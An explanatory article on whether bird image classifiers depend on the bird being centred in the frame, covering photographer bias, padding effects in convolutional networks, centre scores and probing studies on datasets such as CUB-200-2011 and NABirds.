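# Do image classifiers rely on the subject being in the centre of the frame? Testing bird recognition with off-centre birds

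## What it would mean for a bird classifier to rely on position

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In a bird classifier, the labels are usually species. Developers train the classifier on photographs of birds whose species they already know, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its answers mostly match those species. People tend to put the bird in the middle of the frame, a habit that vision researchers call photographer bias. The resulting collection of photographs has a centre bias, meaning that its subjects lie near the middle more often than elsewhere. A trained model can also have a centre bias, in a different sense, if it recognises the same subject better in the middle than at the edge.

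Suppose a birder takes two photographs of a northern cardinal on a fence. In the first, the bird is in the centre, and the classifier labels it "northern cardinal". For the second, the birder swings the camera to the left so that the bird is at the right-hand edge, and the classifier labels it "summer tanager". What does the wrong label show?

On its own, one misclassified off-centre bird is very weak evidence that a classifier relies on position. Moving the camera also brings new background into the frame, and the bird may have turned its head between pictures or had its tail cut off by the edge of the frame (truncation). Test images are also usually centre-cropped, which means they are resized and only the middle part is kept, so the network may have received only half the bird. The bird's size in the picture can matter too. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) pasted objects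 from ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, onto new backgrounds at chosen sizes and positions. One classifier recognised a goldfish that was 112 pixels across in a 224-pixel picture but labelled it a sea lion at 84 pixels. The same classifier recognised a tench, a freshwater fish, in the centre of the picture but labelled it "zucchini" when it was off-centre. Fatima and colleagues attribute this error to misleading features in the background, so position and background can both contribute to a single mistake.

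eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's database of bird sightings, advises users who get poor suggestions from the Lab's identification app, Merlin, to try cropping the photo differently. That may well help, but an improvement wouldn't show that the classifier relies on position either, because a tighter crop enlarges the bird and removes background as well as recentring it.

A fair test must compare a classifier's accuracy when the bird is in the centre with its accuracy when the same bird, at the same size, is at the edge. The difference is the centre-edge gap. Even a gap measured this way doesn't show how the model uses position, and understanding the possibilities requires a rough knowledge of how classifiers work.

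### From pixels to a species name

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the main operation is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, say five by five, across the picture. This grid is called a kernel. At each spot, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the kernel matches. One kernel might respond to the boundary between red and black around a cardinal's bill. Later layers apply their kernels to feature maps instead of pixels, so they respond to larger patterns, such as a crest or a whole head.

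A convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every position in the image. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) describes this as building in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time and the bird shifts forty pixels to the right, the high values in the feature map also shift forty pixels to the right. This property is called translation equivariance. Translation invariance, by contrast, requires the output to stay the same when the subject moves within the frame.

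Pooling was supposed to remove the remaining dependence on position. It replaces many values in a feature map with one, such as their average or maximum. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling, which takes the mean of each final feature map and computes the class scores from those means alone. In an invented seven-by-seven map with 9.8 in the cell where the crest is and zero in the other 48, the mean is 0.2 wherever the crest appears. The operation, in the paper's words, "sums out the spatial information". Earlier networks fed the maps into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every cell, so a crest on the left could affect the class scores differently from one on the right.

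A toy experiment shows why people trusted this design. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained two networks to tell stars from moons on a 200 by 200 pixel canvas. In the 4,000 training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the other two. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with both shapes scattered over the whole canvas. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 100% in training to 51.0%, about chance. The convolutional network with global average pooling stayed at 100%, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network cannot take this positional shortcut "by design".

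That remark is too strong as a general rule, because the arithmetic of convolution and pooling holds exactly only for an image without borders. Kayhan and van Gemert found that networks can pick up position from what happens at the borders, including from zero padding, the zeros that designers add around an image so that the kernel fits.

Vision transformers, the other common design, do not have this guarantee. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every list with a weighted mixture of the others, a step called attention. Many versions include an extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch but collects information from all of them, and the model uses it to choose the final label. Designers normally also add a code for each patch's position in the picture, so the model has this information from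 the start.

### Three hypotheses under one word

People say that a model relies on position if its answer changes when only the bird's position changes. The phrase covers at least three hypotheses, which predict different test results.

A model treats position as class evidence when it uses where the subject is to identify what it is. If feeder birds sit mid-frame in the training photos while hawks, which photographers have to follow across the sky, appear all over the frame, a network could learn to treat a position near the edge as evidence for "hawk". Moving a chickadee to the edge would then shift the prediction towards hawks, and moving a red-tailed hawk to the centre would make it harder to recognise. With this kind of reliance, errors go towards the species that occupied the bird's new position in training, and the centre-edge gap is negative for some species.

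In an extreme case from Kayhan and van Gemert, a network had to tell a red block to the left of a green one from a green block to the left of a red one. Height in the frame is irrelevant to that task, but in the training pictures one class was near the top and the other near the bottom. A version without padding scored 100.0% on test pictures with the same arrangement and 0.2% when the two classes swapped places. Weak recognition cannot push accuracy that far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was classifying by position, even though the order of the colours was enough to separate the classes.

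Position-dependent sensitivity is a milder fault, in which the model uses the bird's appearance but responds to it more weakly in some parts of the frame. A song sparrow in the corner still raises the score for "song sparrow", but by less, and a label that would otherwise have come second ranks first. That label may be another streaky sparrow or whatever the background suggests, which would fit the tench and the zucchini. Accuracy should fall most for species with close look-alikes and hardly at all for unmistakable ones. The drop should also appear in photos of a lone bird on an empty lawn.

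There is evidence of that pattern outside bird recognition. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions, on single objects of fixed size against textured backgrounds. The models recognised objects less well when they were away from the centre, even though the middle of the picture then contained only background texture.

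The third hypothesis is central selection, in which the model favours objects in the middle of the frame over those at the edge. Testing this requires a second object in the picture. If a green heron is at the edge of a pond and a mallard is in the middle, a model with this fault returns "mallard". If central selection is its only fault, it will recognise the heron at its normal rate once the mallard is removed. Chew and colleagues found that when a pot and a chair were both in line with the centre, CLIP gave a high probability to the description "a pot and a chair". When the pot was off to one side but still in plain view, CLIP gave a higher probability to "a chair".

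Such a result in bird pictures may not be due to position. Merlin draws a box around every bird it can find and tries to identify each one, which should remove much of the influence of the frame. Yet eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* warns that when a photo has several birds in it, the app can miss the intended bird and suggest the other species, especially when the intended bird is obscured. The app may suggest the clearer bird's species wherever the birds are in the frame. The pond picture therefore needs a counterpart with the heron in the middle and the mallard at the edge. If the model still returns "mallard", the mallard was easier to identify for reasons other than its position.

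A model can have all of these faults at once, and the centre-edge gap averaged over all species is not enough to tell them apart. The average gap can even be zero when the model uses position as evidence of species, because gains at the edge for some species can cancel out losses for others.

### When position carries no information about the species

Position can work as class evidence only if position and label go together in the training data. Mutual information measures how far they do. Let Y be the species label and P the bird's position, for instance the grid cell that contains the centre of its bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle around the bird). For variables with separate values like these, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the formula

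I(Y;P) = Σ_y Σ_p Pr(y, p) · log [ Pr(y, p) / (Pr(y) · Pr(p)) ]

where Pr(y, p) is the share of pictures that show species y at position p. If every species has the same spread of positions, Pr(y, p) equals Pr(y) · Pr(p), every logarithm is log 1, and the sum is zero. The birds do not have to be evenly spread over the frame for this to happen. They can all crowd the middle, as long as chickadees crowd it no more than hawks do. A collection with a severe centre bias can have an I(Y;P) of exactly zero.

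Now take any rule that uses position alone and names species g(p) for a bird at position p. It is right with probability

Σ_p Pr(p) · Pr(Y = g(p) | p).

If position and species have zero mutual information, knowing the position p doesn't change the probability of any species. Pr(Y = g(p) | p) therefore equals Pr(Y = g(p)), which cannot exceed the share of the most common species. So the rule g is no more accurate than naming that species every time. With 200 equally common species, its accuracy is 0.5%. A classifier that scores 80% on such pictures must be using something other than position.

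P has to stand for the whole position, though. In the stars and moons pictures, the quarter of the canvas determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two equally common classes. But the left half of the canvas holds as many stars as moons, as does the top half, and distance from the centre doesn't help either. Guyon and Elisseeff describe the same pattern, the XOR problem, in which two variables that are useless separately can be used together to distinguish the classes.

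They also show that a variable that is useless alone can improve a prediction when combined with a useful one, which limits what the argument proves about birds. Many lenses darken the corners of a picture. Suppose two gull species differ mainly in the grey of their backs, and photographers frame both in the same way. Position alone doesn't distinguish the species, but it helps in judging the grey, because a gull in the corner has a paler back than one that looks equally dark in the centre. A model that corrected for this would depend on position and be more accurate as a result.

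Position can matter in a worse way even when the mutual information I(Y;P) is zero. I(Y;P) describes the pictures and doesn't constrain how a network behaves in places where it had little training. If hardly any bird of any species was near the edge, training did little to correct weak responses there, so both position-dependent sensitivity and central selection remain possible. A network can even use position as class evidence if the training sample is small. With about thirty training pictures per species, some species will be off-centre by chance, and a network can fit that pattern, although doing so won't help it on new pictures.

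The argument fails when the labels and the framing are linked. The clearest case is a classifier that separates pictures with a bird from pictures without one. If only the pictures with a bird have something in the middle, a detector of things in the middle will do fairly well without using any feature specific to birds. Species can differ in framing too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection is half soaring raptors and half feeder birds, and that 60% of the raptors but 90% of the feeder birds are in the centre. The mutual information between position and type of bird is only about 0.09 bits, yet a rule that labels central birds "feeder bird" and the rest "raptor" is right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

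Although their paper aims to remove position information from networks, Kayhan and van Gemert concede that a model should use it where it truly separates the classes. This becomes a problem when the same model is used on pictures with different framing, such as those from a fixed camera at a nest. Anyone who has the bounding boxes for a collection can check for a link between position and class by counting where the birds of each class appear.

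### Two collections of bird photographs

Two public collections come with those boxes. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe one of them, CUB-200-2011, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species, and each photograph comes with a bounding box and the locations of 15 body parts. They collected the pictures through Flickr searches and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter them. The birds are flying, swimming or perching, and some are partly behind branches.

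NABirds is larger and has finer categories. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) describes its 48,562 photographs of North American birds in 555 categories, again with bounding boxes and curated by experts. The experts split a species into several categories where sex, age or plumage changes the bird's appearance, so two species of hawk make six categories. Photographers have little reason to frame a male and a female of one species differently, so position is probably even less useful for telling these categories apart than for telling species apart.

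Van Horn and colleagues also had experts check CUB-200-2011, who found 494 wrong labels, a little over 4% of the pictures. These errors are tolerable in a position test because a wrong label usually counts against the model both when the bird is in the centre and when it is at the edge, so most of the effect cancels when the two accuracies are subtracted. The filtering is a bigger concern, because paid workers had thrown out an average of 11.6% of the correct pictures of a species, and the hardest pictures were the most likely to be removed. Those probably included small or awkwardly placed birds, which would make the collection tidier than what birders upload.

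Caltech warns that some CUB-200-2011 images are also in ImageNet, on which many networks are pretrained. Such a network may already have trained on a test photograph with the bird in its original position. That alone could make it more accurate on the original than on a copy with the bird moved.

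## Measuring how centred the training and test pictures are

Before building a test with off-centre birds, it helps to measure where the birds are in existing pictures. If a test collection has hardly any birds near the edge, high accuracy on it doesn't show that the classifier can recognise them there. If the training collection also has hardly any, a gap in accuracy between the centre and the edge would be unsurprising. Birds near the edge can be counted directly using bounding boxes, but the results are easy to misread without some idea of how the other birds came to be in the middle.

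### How birds end up in the middle

Photographers tend to put their subject in the centre of the frame. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen (2015), in *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images*, explain this photographer bias as a way of giving the subject more emphasis and size relative to the background. Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, trace the habit to the eye. Only the fovea, a small spot on the retina, provides detailed vision, so people centre whatever matters in their field of view. That may be so, but bird photographers have a simpler reason, because a small, moving bird is easiest to keep in the picture if it is in the middle.

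People also tend to look at the middle of a picture first, so eye-tracking alone can't show where photographers put their subjects. Chew and colleagues call this habit viewing strategy and distinguish it from photographer bias. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen measured the positions of the subjects themselves, using 1,000 web photographs with the main object outlined. With each picture's width and height scaled to 1, the average object centre was at (0.502, 0.502). The standard deviation was about 0.15 in each direction, compared with 0.29 for objects scattered evenly over the frame. The distances from the centre fitted a half-Gaussian curve, which is highest at zero and falls away like one side of a bell. On that fit, half the objects have their centres inside a circle that covers 6% of the frame.

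However, those photographs came from a collection whose compilers had gathered more than 60,000 pictures and kept only ones with a distinct foreground object, so the photographs were not a random sample of what people take. The survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014) distinguishes "capture bias", which comes from how pictures are composed and most often takes the form of centre bias, from "selection bias", which comes from preferring certain pictures. Selection can strengthen a centre bias even if nobody selects for position, and the filtering of CUB-200-2011 probably did so.

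Researchers can also use a classifier to filter pictures. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a paper on locating objects in pictures, gathered five new Flickr photographs for each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011. Three people removed irrelevant pictures by hand. The researchers then pruned the rest using the scores of a network trained on the original CUB photographs, so that the new pictures would match the old ones. If that network recognised central birds more easily, this step could have favoured pictures of them.

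The difference between collections is clearest in the size of the birds. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) compares the boxes in several collections. In CUB-200-2011, NABirds and the bird classes of ImageNet, half the birds have a box that covers more than about 40% of the picture. In iNat2017, which comes from the nature-recording site iNaturalist, half the boxes cover less than about 7%. An iNaturalist photograph serves as evidence that a species was present, so the bird can be far away. Birds can be even smaller in video frames, which nobody composes one by one. In the 6,016 frames of *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026), the median box covers about 0.3% of the image.

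The last stage is preparing the pictures for the network. For testing, the usual routine resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, note that this has been standard since AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, and that it exploits ImageNet's known centre bias. An off-centre bird that survives the crop ends up further from the centre relative to the size of the frame. In a 3:2 landscape photograph, for example, a bird three-quarters of the way across has its centre at pixel 288 after the picture is resized to 384 pixels wide. The crop starts at pixel 80, so the bird is 93% of the way across the cropped picture.

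Training usually involves random crops instead. For example, Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a network on random crops of varying shape, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with left-to-right flips. Random cropping shifts central birds by only a limited amount. A window that covers 70% of the picture's width always includes the middle, and a bird there will end up between 29% and 71% of the way across the crop. The same window includes a point 5% from the left edge only about one time in six. Most of the crops therefore leave out a bird at the edge of the picture, and a central bird rarely ends up near the edge of a crop.

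### A score for centredness

Fatima and colleagues propose a centre score for each class. Measure an object's position (x, y) as fractions of the picture's width and height, so that the centre of the picture is at (0.5, 0.5). The score for one object is then

1 − max( |x − 0.5|, |y − 0.5| )

and the score for the class is the average over all its objects and pictures. Only the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances counts.

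Suppose a picture is 500 pixels square and the bird's box starts 300 pixels from the left and 120 from the top, with a width of 150 and a height of 160. The centre of the box is at pixel (375, 200), or (0.75, 0.40) as fractions of the picture's width and height. The bird is 0.25 from the centre horizontally and 0.10 vertically, and subtracting the larger offset from 1 gives a score of 0.75. A bird exactly in the middle scores 1, and one whose centre lies on the edge of the frame scores 0.5, which is the minimum as long as the box stays within the picture. A class average of 0.75 is halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

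Very different positions can produce the same score. A bird at (0.75, 0.75), well towards a corner, also scores 0.75, as does a class with half its birds at the exact centre and half on the edge. The score also doesn't measure direction, so ducks that sit low in the frame and hawks that fly high in it can have identical scores, although position alone would distinguish many of them.

Size is a more serious complication, because a large box cannot be far off-centre without leaving the picture. For a box that takes up the same share s of the width and of the height, the lowest possible score is (1 + s)/2. If the box is equally likely to be anywhere inside the frame, its average score is 1 − (1 − s)/3. Applied to the median bird sizes above, these formulas give:

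| Share of the picture that the box covers | Lowest possible score | Average score with random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (CUB-200-2011, NABirds, ImageNet birds) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 7% (iNat2017) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.3% (bluebird video) | 0.53 | 0.68 |

A score of 0.88 would therefore be strong evidence that the bluebirds are centred in their frames, but it would be no evidence that a typical bird in CUB-200-2011 is centred.

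Fatima and colleagues found that most ImageNet classes are highly centred. In the validation pictures, most object centres lie around the middle of the frame, some form a cross along the horizontal and vertical lines through it, and very few lie in the corners. But the objects fill half the picture on average, and boxes of that size would score about 0.90 even if placed at random, and could not have their centres in the corners. Object size may also explain the cross, since an object that spans the full height of a picture can only be off-centre sideways. "Toyshop" has the highest centre score and the largest objects, as one would expect if a shop fills the frame. "Volleyball" has the lowest centre score.

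Photographer bias still seems to partly explain the centring. Szabó and Horváth mapped the objects in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that typically have several objects each, and found that these too were most often in the middle and rarely near the edges.

### Nine crops from every picture

Taesiri and colleagues looked for centre bias without using boxes. They resized each picture to 36 scales, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels, and divided it into a three-by-three grid. At each scale, they cut out a 224 by 224 pixel crop around the middle of each cell and classified each crop separately. They later discarded scales that added nothing, leaving an average of about 25 per location. They counted a location as successful for a picture if the classifier gave a correct label for at least one of its crops. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional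 network.

| Collection | Centre | Worst off-centre location | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with ReaL labels | 96.8% | 94.5% | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.9% | 38.3% | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 62.5% | 57.1% | 5.4 |
| ObjectNet | 69.3% | 46.8% | 22.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.5% | 21.2% | 25.3 |

The ReaL labels are a later relabelling of ImageNet in which one picture can have several correct labels. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed household objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

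Taesiri and colleagues conclude that ObjectNet and ImageNet-A have a strong centre bias. Their result doesn't show that ResNet-50 has one, because each crop becomes the network's entire input. If an object is in the top left of a photograph, the crop from the top-left cell puts it near the middle of that input.

If a network could recognise things only in the exact middle of its input, and a collection's objects were spread evenly over the nine cells, accuracy would be about the same at all nine locations and the network's extreme centre bias would not show. If instead the network were perfectly translation-invariant and every object were in the middle of its picture, many crops from the corners would miss the object, so accuracy there would fall even though the network has no centre bias. The test does not quite perfectly separate the centring of the pictures from the network's bias, since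 at the smallest scales the whole picture fits inside the crop and a change of location shifts the object within the input. But a location needs only one successful scale, so weakness at some scales need not lower its accuracy.

The difference is only a rough measure even of where the objects are. ImageNet's is only 2.2 points although its objects are concentrated near the middle, probably because an object that fills half the picture extends into most of the crops. In ObjectNet, the crops to the left and right of the centre reached about 62%, but those above and below reached only 48% and 50%. Taesiri and colleagues attribute ObjectNet's centre bias to the shape of phone pictures, whose sides are in the ratio 2:3 or 9:16. In an upright picture the grid cells are taller than they are wide, so moving the crop one step up takes it further from a central object than moving it one step sideways.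 Lucky guesses also affect the results. The researchers estimate that 36 random guesses among ImageNet-A's 200 classes would include the right one for 18% of the pictures, not far below the 21.2% at its worst location.

A model can therefore score higher on such a collection by zooming in. Enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and keeping only the middle raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from almost zero to 14.6%.

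Bounding boxes allow a more direct measurement for ObjectNet. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew them by hand in 18,574 pictures from 113 of its classes and plotted where the objects are. The descriptive labels in *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) are less useful for this. People marked how each ImageNet validation picture differs from typical pictures of its class, and about 80% of the pictures were marked "pose". That category covers both the subject's posture and its place in the frame, so it can't be used to count off-centre subjects.

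### Measuring a bird collection

Few published studies measure where the bird sits in the frame in bird photo collections. *Elusive Images* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2024) plots the distance from the centre of the picture to the centre of the box around the bird for CUB-200-2011 and for iCub, the paper's own set of 16,876 iNaturalist photographs of the same 200 species. There seem to be no published centre scores by species for CUB-200-2011 or NABirds, or estimates of how well position alone predicts the species. Anyone who needs these figures will have to compute them from the box files.

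Anderson and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier five times each and counted how many of the 30 identified each test picture correctly. In most of their collections, which included aircraft, cars and fungi as well as birds, this count did not correlate with the subject's distance from the centre. In iCub and NABirds it did correlate with size, and smaller birds were harder to identify. Centring is still worth measuring, because if most subjects are large and well framed, their distances from the centre vary little and a correlation would be hard to detect. The few off-centre birds may also have been easier to identify for other reasons, such as a plain background.

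The first step is to convert every box to relative coordinates and plot the centres, with separate plots for small and large birds to show how size limits where the centre can be. It is best to do this both before and after the centre crop.

The next step is to compute the centre score for each species and compare it with a baseline. A simple baseline is the average score after moving each box to a few hundred random places inside its own picture. If a species scores well above its baseline, its birds are more central than their size alone would explain.

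Small differences between species' average scores may be due to chance. If the scores of individual birds have a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure), the average over 60 photographs has a standard error of about 0.01. Among 200 species with identical framing, the highest and lowest averages would still differ by roughly 0.06.

Even large differences in the score would not show how much a classifier could gain from them. A second classifier could estimate this if it were trained on only the coordinates of the box, without the picture, and tested on photographs that it was not trained on. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) or a small neural network would be suitable. A linear model could miss a pattern like that of the stars and moons, in which neither coordinate is informative without the other. If the photographers' names are available, all the pictures by one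 person should go either into training or into testing, because a photographer with a fixed style and a favourite species could otherwise create a link between position and species that does not hold for other photographers.

The box's width and height can themselves help identify the bird, since a standing heron has a taller box than a swimming duck. Large boxes have to be near the middle, so even a classifier given only the centre coordinates may be inferring size from them. The effect of position can therefore be measured by how much a classifier given only the width and height improves when it is also given the centre coordinates.

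The results also need comparing with those from always guessing the most common species. In a hypothetical test set of 6,000 pictures, divided equally among 200 species, guessing gets about 30 right, or 0.5%, and chance will usually keep the number between 19 and 41. A coordinates-only classifier that gets 90 right has clearly found a link between the box and the species, but its 1.5% accuracy could explain very little of an image classifier's 80%. Whether the correct answers are concentrated in a few species is worth checking, because position could help a network most with those species. When the species are unevenly represented, shuffling the labels and retraining a few dozen times is a safer way to find the range that chance produces.

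If the aim is to find out what a particular network could have learned, the coordinates should go through the same crops and flips as its training pictures. For example, left-to-right flips remove any link between a species and one side of the frame, so the network could not learn from a difference that appears only in the original boxes.

*Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* applies a similar design to geography, using a network trained to predict species from only the location where each iNaturalist photograph was taken. Combining this network's predictions with those of an image classifier raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.0%. The bird's coordinates in the frame can be tested in the same way. If adding them makes an image classifier more accurate on new photographs, position holds information about the species that the classifier was not fully using.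 If adding them makes no difference, even though the coordinates alone predict species better than guessing, the classifier may already be using position, or it may get the same information from the bird's appearance.

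## How networks come to register position

A link between position and species in the training pictures can affect a classifier only if the network can register where the bird is. Convolution and global average pooling don't register position away from the borders. Convolutional networks get position information from details that designers introduced for other reasons, chiefly the handling of borders, while designers of vision transformers add it deliberately.

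### How zero padding gives position away

Kayhan and van Gemert explain the effect of borders using a single row of pixels, x[1] to x[n]. A filter with 2k + 1 weights, numbered from −k to k, produces the output

y[t] = Σ_j f[j] · x[t − j], with j running from −k to k.

Take a three-wide filter (k = 1) in which f[−1] is 1 and the other two weights are zero. Only one term of the sum remains, so y[t] = x[t + 1]. Each output cell copies its right-hand neighbour, and the whole row moves one place to the left. The last cell has no right-hand neighbour, so zero padding supplies a 0. In a row of five pixels with one bright dot, the position of the dot now matters:

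| Input | Output | Maximum of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

The dot at the left end would have to move to place 0, which the output doesn't have, so it is lost, while the dot at the right end remains. Maximum pooling then returns 0 for the first row and 1 for the second, and average pooling returns 0 and 0.2. Pooling still ignores position, but the results differ because one dot was lost before pooling.

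A second layer with the same filter also loses a dot that started in the second cell, and each further layer loses one more cell. In deep layers, one cell stands for many pixels. The last feature maps of a ResNet are usually seven cells wide for a 224-pixel picture, so a shift of one cell there can discard a strip 32 pixels wide.

Kayhan and van Gemert confirmed that a network can learn such filters. They pasted the same image patch into either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a picture and trained a network to classify the pictures by the patch's location. The network made no errors, though it had only one layer with a single five-by-five kernel, followed by maximum pooling over the whole map.

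The researchers then tested how far from the border networks could still detect position. They shrank ImageNet pictures to 56 pixels, placed each in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square 112 pixels wide, and surrounded the square with black borders of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, could still distinguish the two locations with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a 224-pixel picture is more than 112 pixels from the border, so this range covers the whole frame. The researchers had trained these networks, or at least their final layers, to identify location, which bird classification does not directly require. But networks with frozen weights from ordinary ImageNet training could distinguish the locations further from the border than networks with random weights, so training on object names alone had made their filters more sensitive to position.

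Padding also marks the border directly. Over a patch of uniform colour, a kernel gives the same value everywhere except at the border, where the padded zeros change the sum. The next layer spreads this difference further inward. *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) traced the spread in a network for one-dimensional sensor signals by feeding it a constant input and using averaging filters, so any change in the output had to come from the padding. After the fifth layer, the zeros affected more than half of the values.

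Other kinds of padding leave no such mark on a uniform picture. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) tested networks that predict how objects will move. When the background had the same value everywhere, the networks could determine positions with zero padding, but not when the padding mirrored the pixels at the border, repeated the outermost ones or wrapped round to the opposite side. When the background was a fixed pattern of random values, every kind of padding worked, because the pattern identified each place. The background seen by a fixed nest camera may also let a network determine position.

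### Why pixels near the border count for less

A filter also uses pixels near the border fewer times than interior pixels. With zero padding, a filter of width 2k + 1 uses an interior pixel 2k + 1 times, once with each weight. It uses the a-th pixel from the border only a + k times if a is k or less. A three-wide filter therefore uses the outermost pixel twice instead of three times. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a three-by-three filter uses a corner pixel 2 × 2 = 4 times and an interior pixel 3 × 3 = 9 times.

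Leaving out the padding makes this worse, because the kernel then uses the corner pixel only once. Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that position is easiest to exploit when convolution has no padding. This fits their result with the red and green blocks, where the network that classified by position had no padding.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, followed the imbalance through many layers. They set all of a network's weights to 1 and counted the routes by which each input pixel can reach the final feature map. For a plain stack of three-by-three layers with zero padding, the counts work out as follows:

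| Layers | Routes from a corner pixel | Routes from an interior pixel | Corner as a share of interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 25 | 81 | 31% |
| 3 | 169 | 729 | 23% |
| 4 | 1,225 | 6,561 | 19% |

Alsallakh and colleagues describe the difference as growing exponentially with depth, which is true of the difference in the number of routes (from 5 to 5,336 in the table), but the corner pixel's share falls much more slowly. Real weights are also not all 1, and training can make up for some of the shortfall. Most of a bird at the edge of the frame lies further in than its outermost pixels.

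Border effects can nevertheless hide an object completely. Alsallakh and colleagues investigated a detector that found a small traffic light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly. They fed the network a blank picture, which should have produced almost uniform feature maps, but the maps contained lines parallel to the borders. These lines began at the padding and spread inwards over the layers. In a band near the top of the frame, they raised the score for "background". A clearly visible traffic light in that band scored only 7%, but the detector found it with a high score when the researchers shifted the whole scene up or down. Replacing the zeros in the padding with mirrored pixels removed the blind spot.

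This is a clear case of position-dependent sensitivity, since the object and its size stayed the same. The effect is more likely with small objects, because a bird that fills half the picture extends well beyond any such band.

At the usual image size of 224 pixels, padding also affects opposite sides of the image differently. Some layers shrink the feature map by moving the kernel two pixels at a time. If the kernel is three pixels wide and each row has one zero added at each end, the kernel is centred on pixels 1, 3, 5, and so on up to 223. In its first position it covers the zero on the left, but in its last it covers pixels 222 to 224 and misses the zero on the right. At a width of 225 pixels, the last centre is pixel 225, so the kernel covers both zeros. ResNets have five layers that shrink the map this way, and all five cover the padding equally on both sides only if the image width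 is one more than a multiple of 32.

Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided average kernels in ResNets trained at 224 pixels and much more symmetrical ones after retraining at 225. The extra pixel held no picture content, yet accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five retrained networks. Evenly applied padding may not be the only reason for the gain, because the larger input also enlarges a ResNet's final feature map from seven cells across to eight. Given the lopsided kernels, a result for birds at the left edge of the frame may not hold at the right.

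### Reading position out of the features

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal values while the network's own weights stay fixed. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) used one to test whether networks trained only to name objects also encode information about position. They trained a single convolutional layer on the feature maps of VGG16 and ResNet-152, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, to produce the same target image for every photograph, one that gets steadily brighter from left to right.

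The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true brightness, where 1 means the order was right throughout and 0 means no relation. ResNet-152 scored 0.93 and VGG16 scored 0.74. The same probe scored only 0.01 when applied directly to the pixels, so the probe alone could not account for the networks' scores. ResNet-152 scored 0.99 on a completely white picture, which rules out clues in the photographs as the main source of position information.

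Position was easier to read from the deeper layers. When the probe used only one of VGG16's five blocks at a time, it scored 0.10, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66, from the first block to the last. Later blocks generally have more feature maps, which give a probe more inputs, but the fourth and fifth have the same number, so this doesn't explain the rise between them. Scores would be expected to rise with depth if the signal starts at the border and moves inwards layer by layer.

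When the researchers removed the zero padding from VGG16, the probe's score fell from 0.74 to 0.38. That comparison is imperfect because the network had been trained with padding, and removing it would disturb every feature, including those unrelated to position. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a small five-layer network from scratch with each kind of padding. The probe scored 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with wrapping, 0.22 with repeated border pixels, 0.21 with mirrored ones and 0.20 with no padding. They suggest that wrapping came second because it joins opposite sides of the picture, which seldom match, leaving a visible seam.

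The low score without padding is compatible with Kayhan and van Gemert's finding that such networks were the easiest to exploit, because the two tests measure different things. The probe needs a marker of position in each cell, which zeros at the border provide. Kayhan and van Gemert's networks only needed an object to produce a weaker total response in one place than in another, which can happen without such a marker.

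A high probe score shows that the features encode position, but not that the classifier uses it to choose a species. Establishing that the classifier uses position requires an intervention, such as silencing the channels that carry it.

### Separate weights for every place

Older networks, including AlexNet and VGG, flatten the final feature maps into one long list and pass it to fully connected layers. In VGG16, the list has 25,088 values, from 512 maps of seven by seven cells. The first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights, because it uses a separate weight to connect each value to each of 4,096 outputs.

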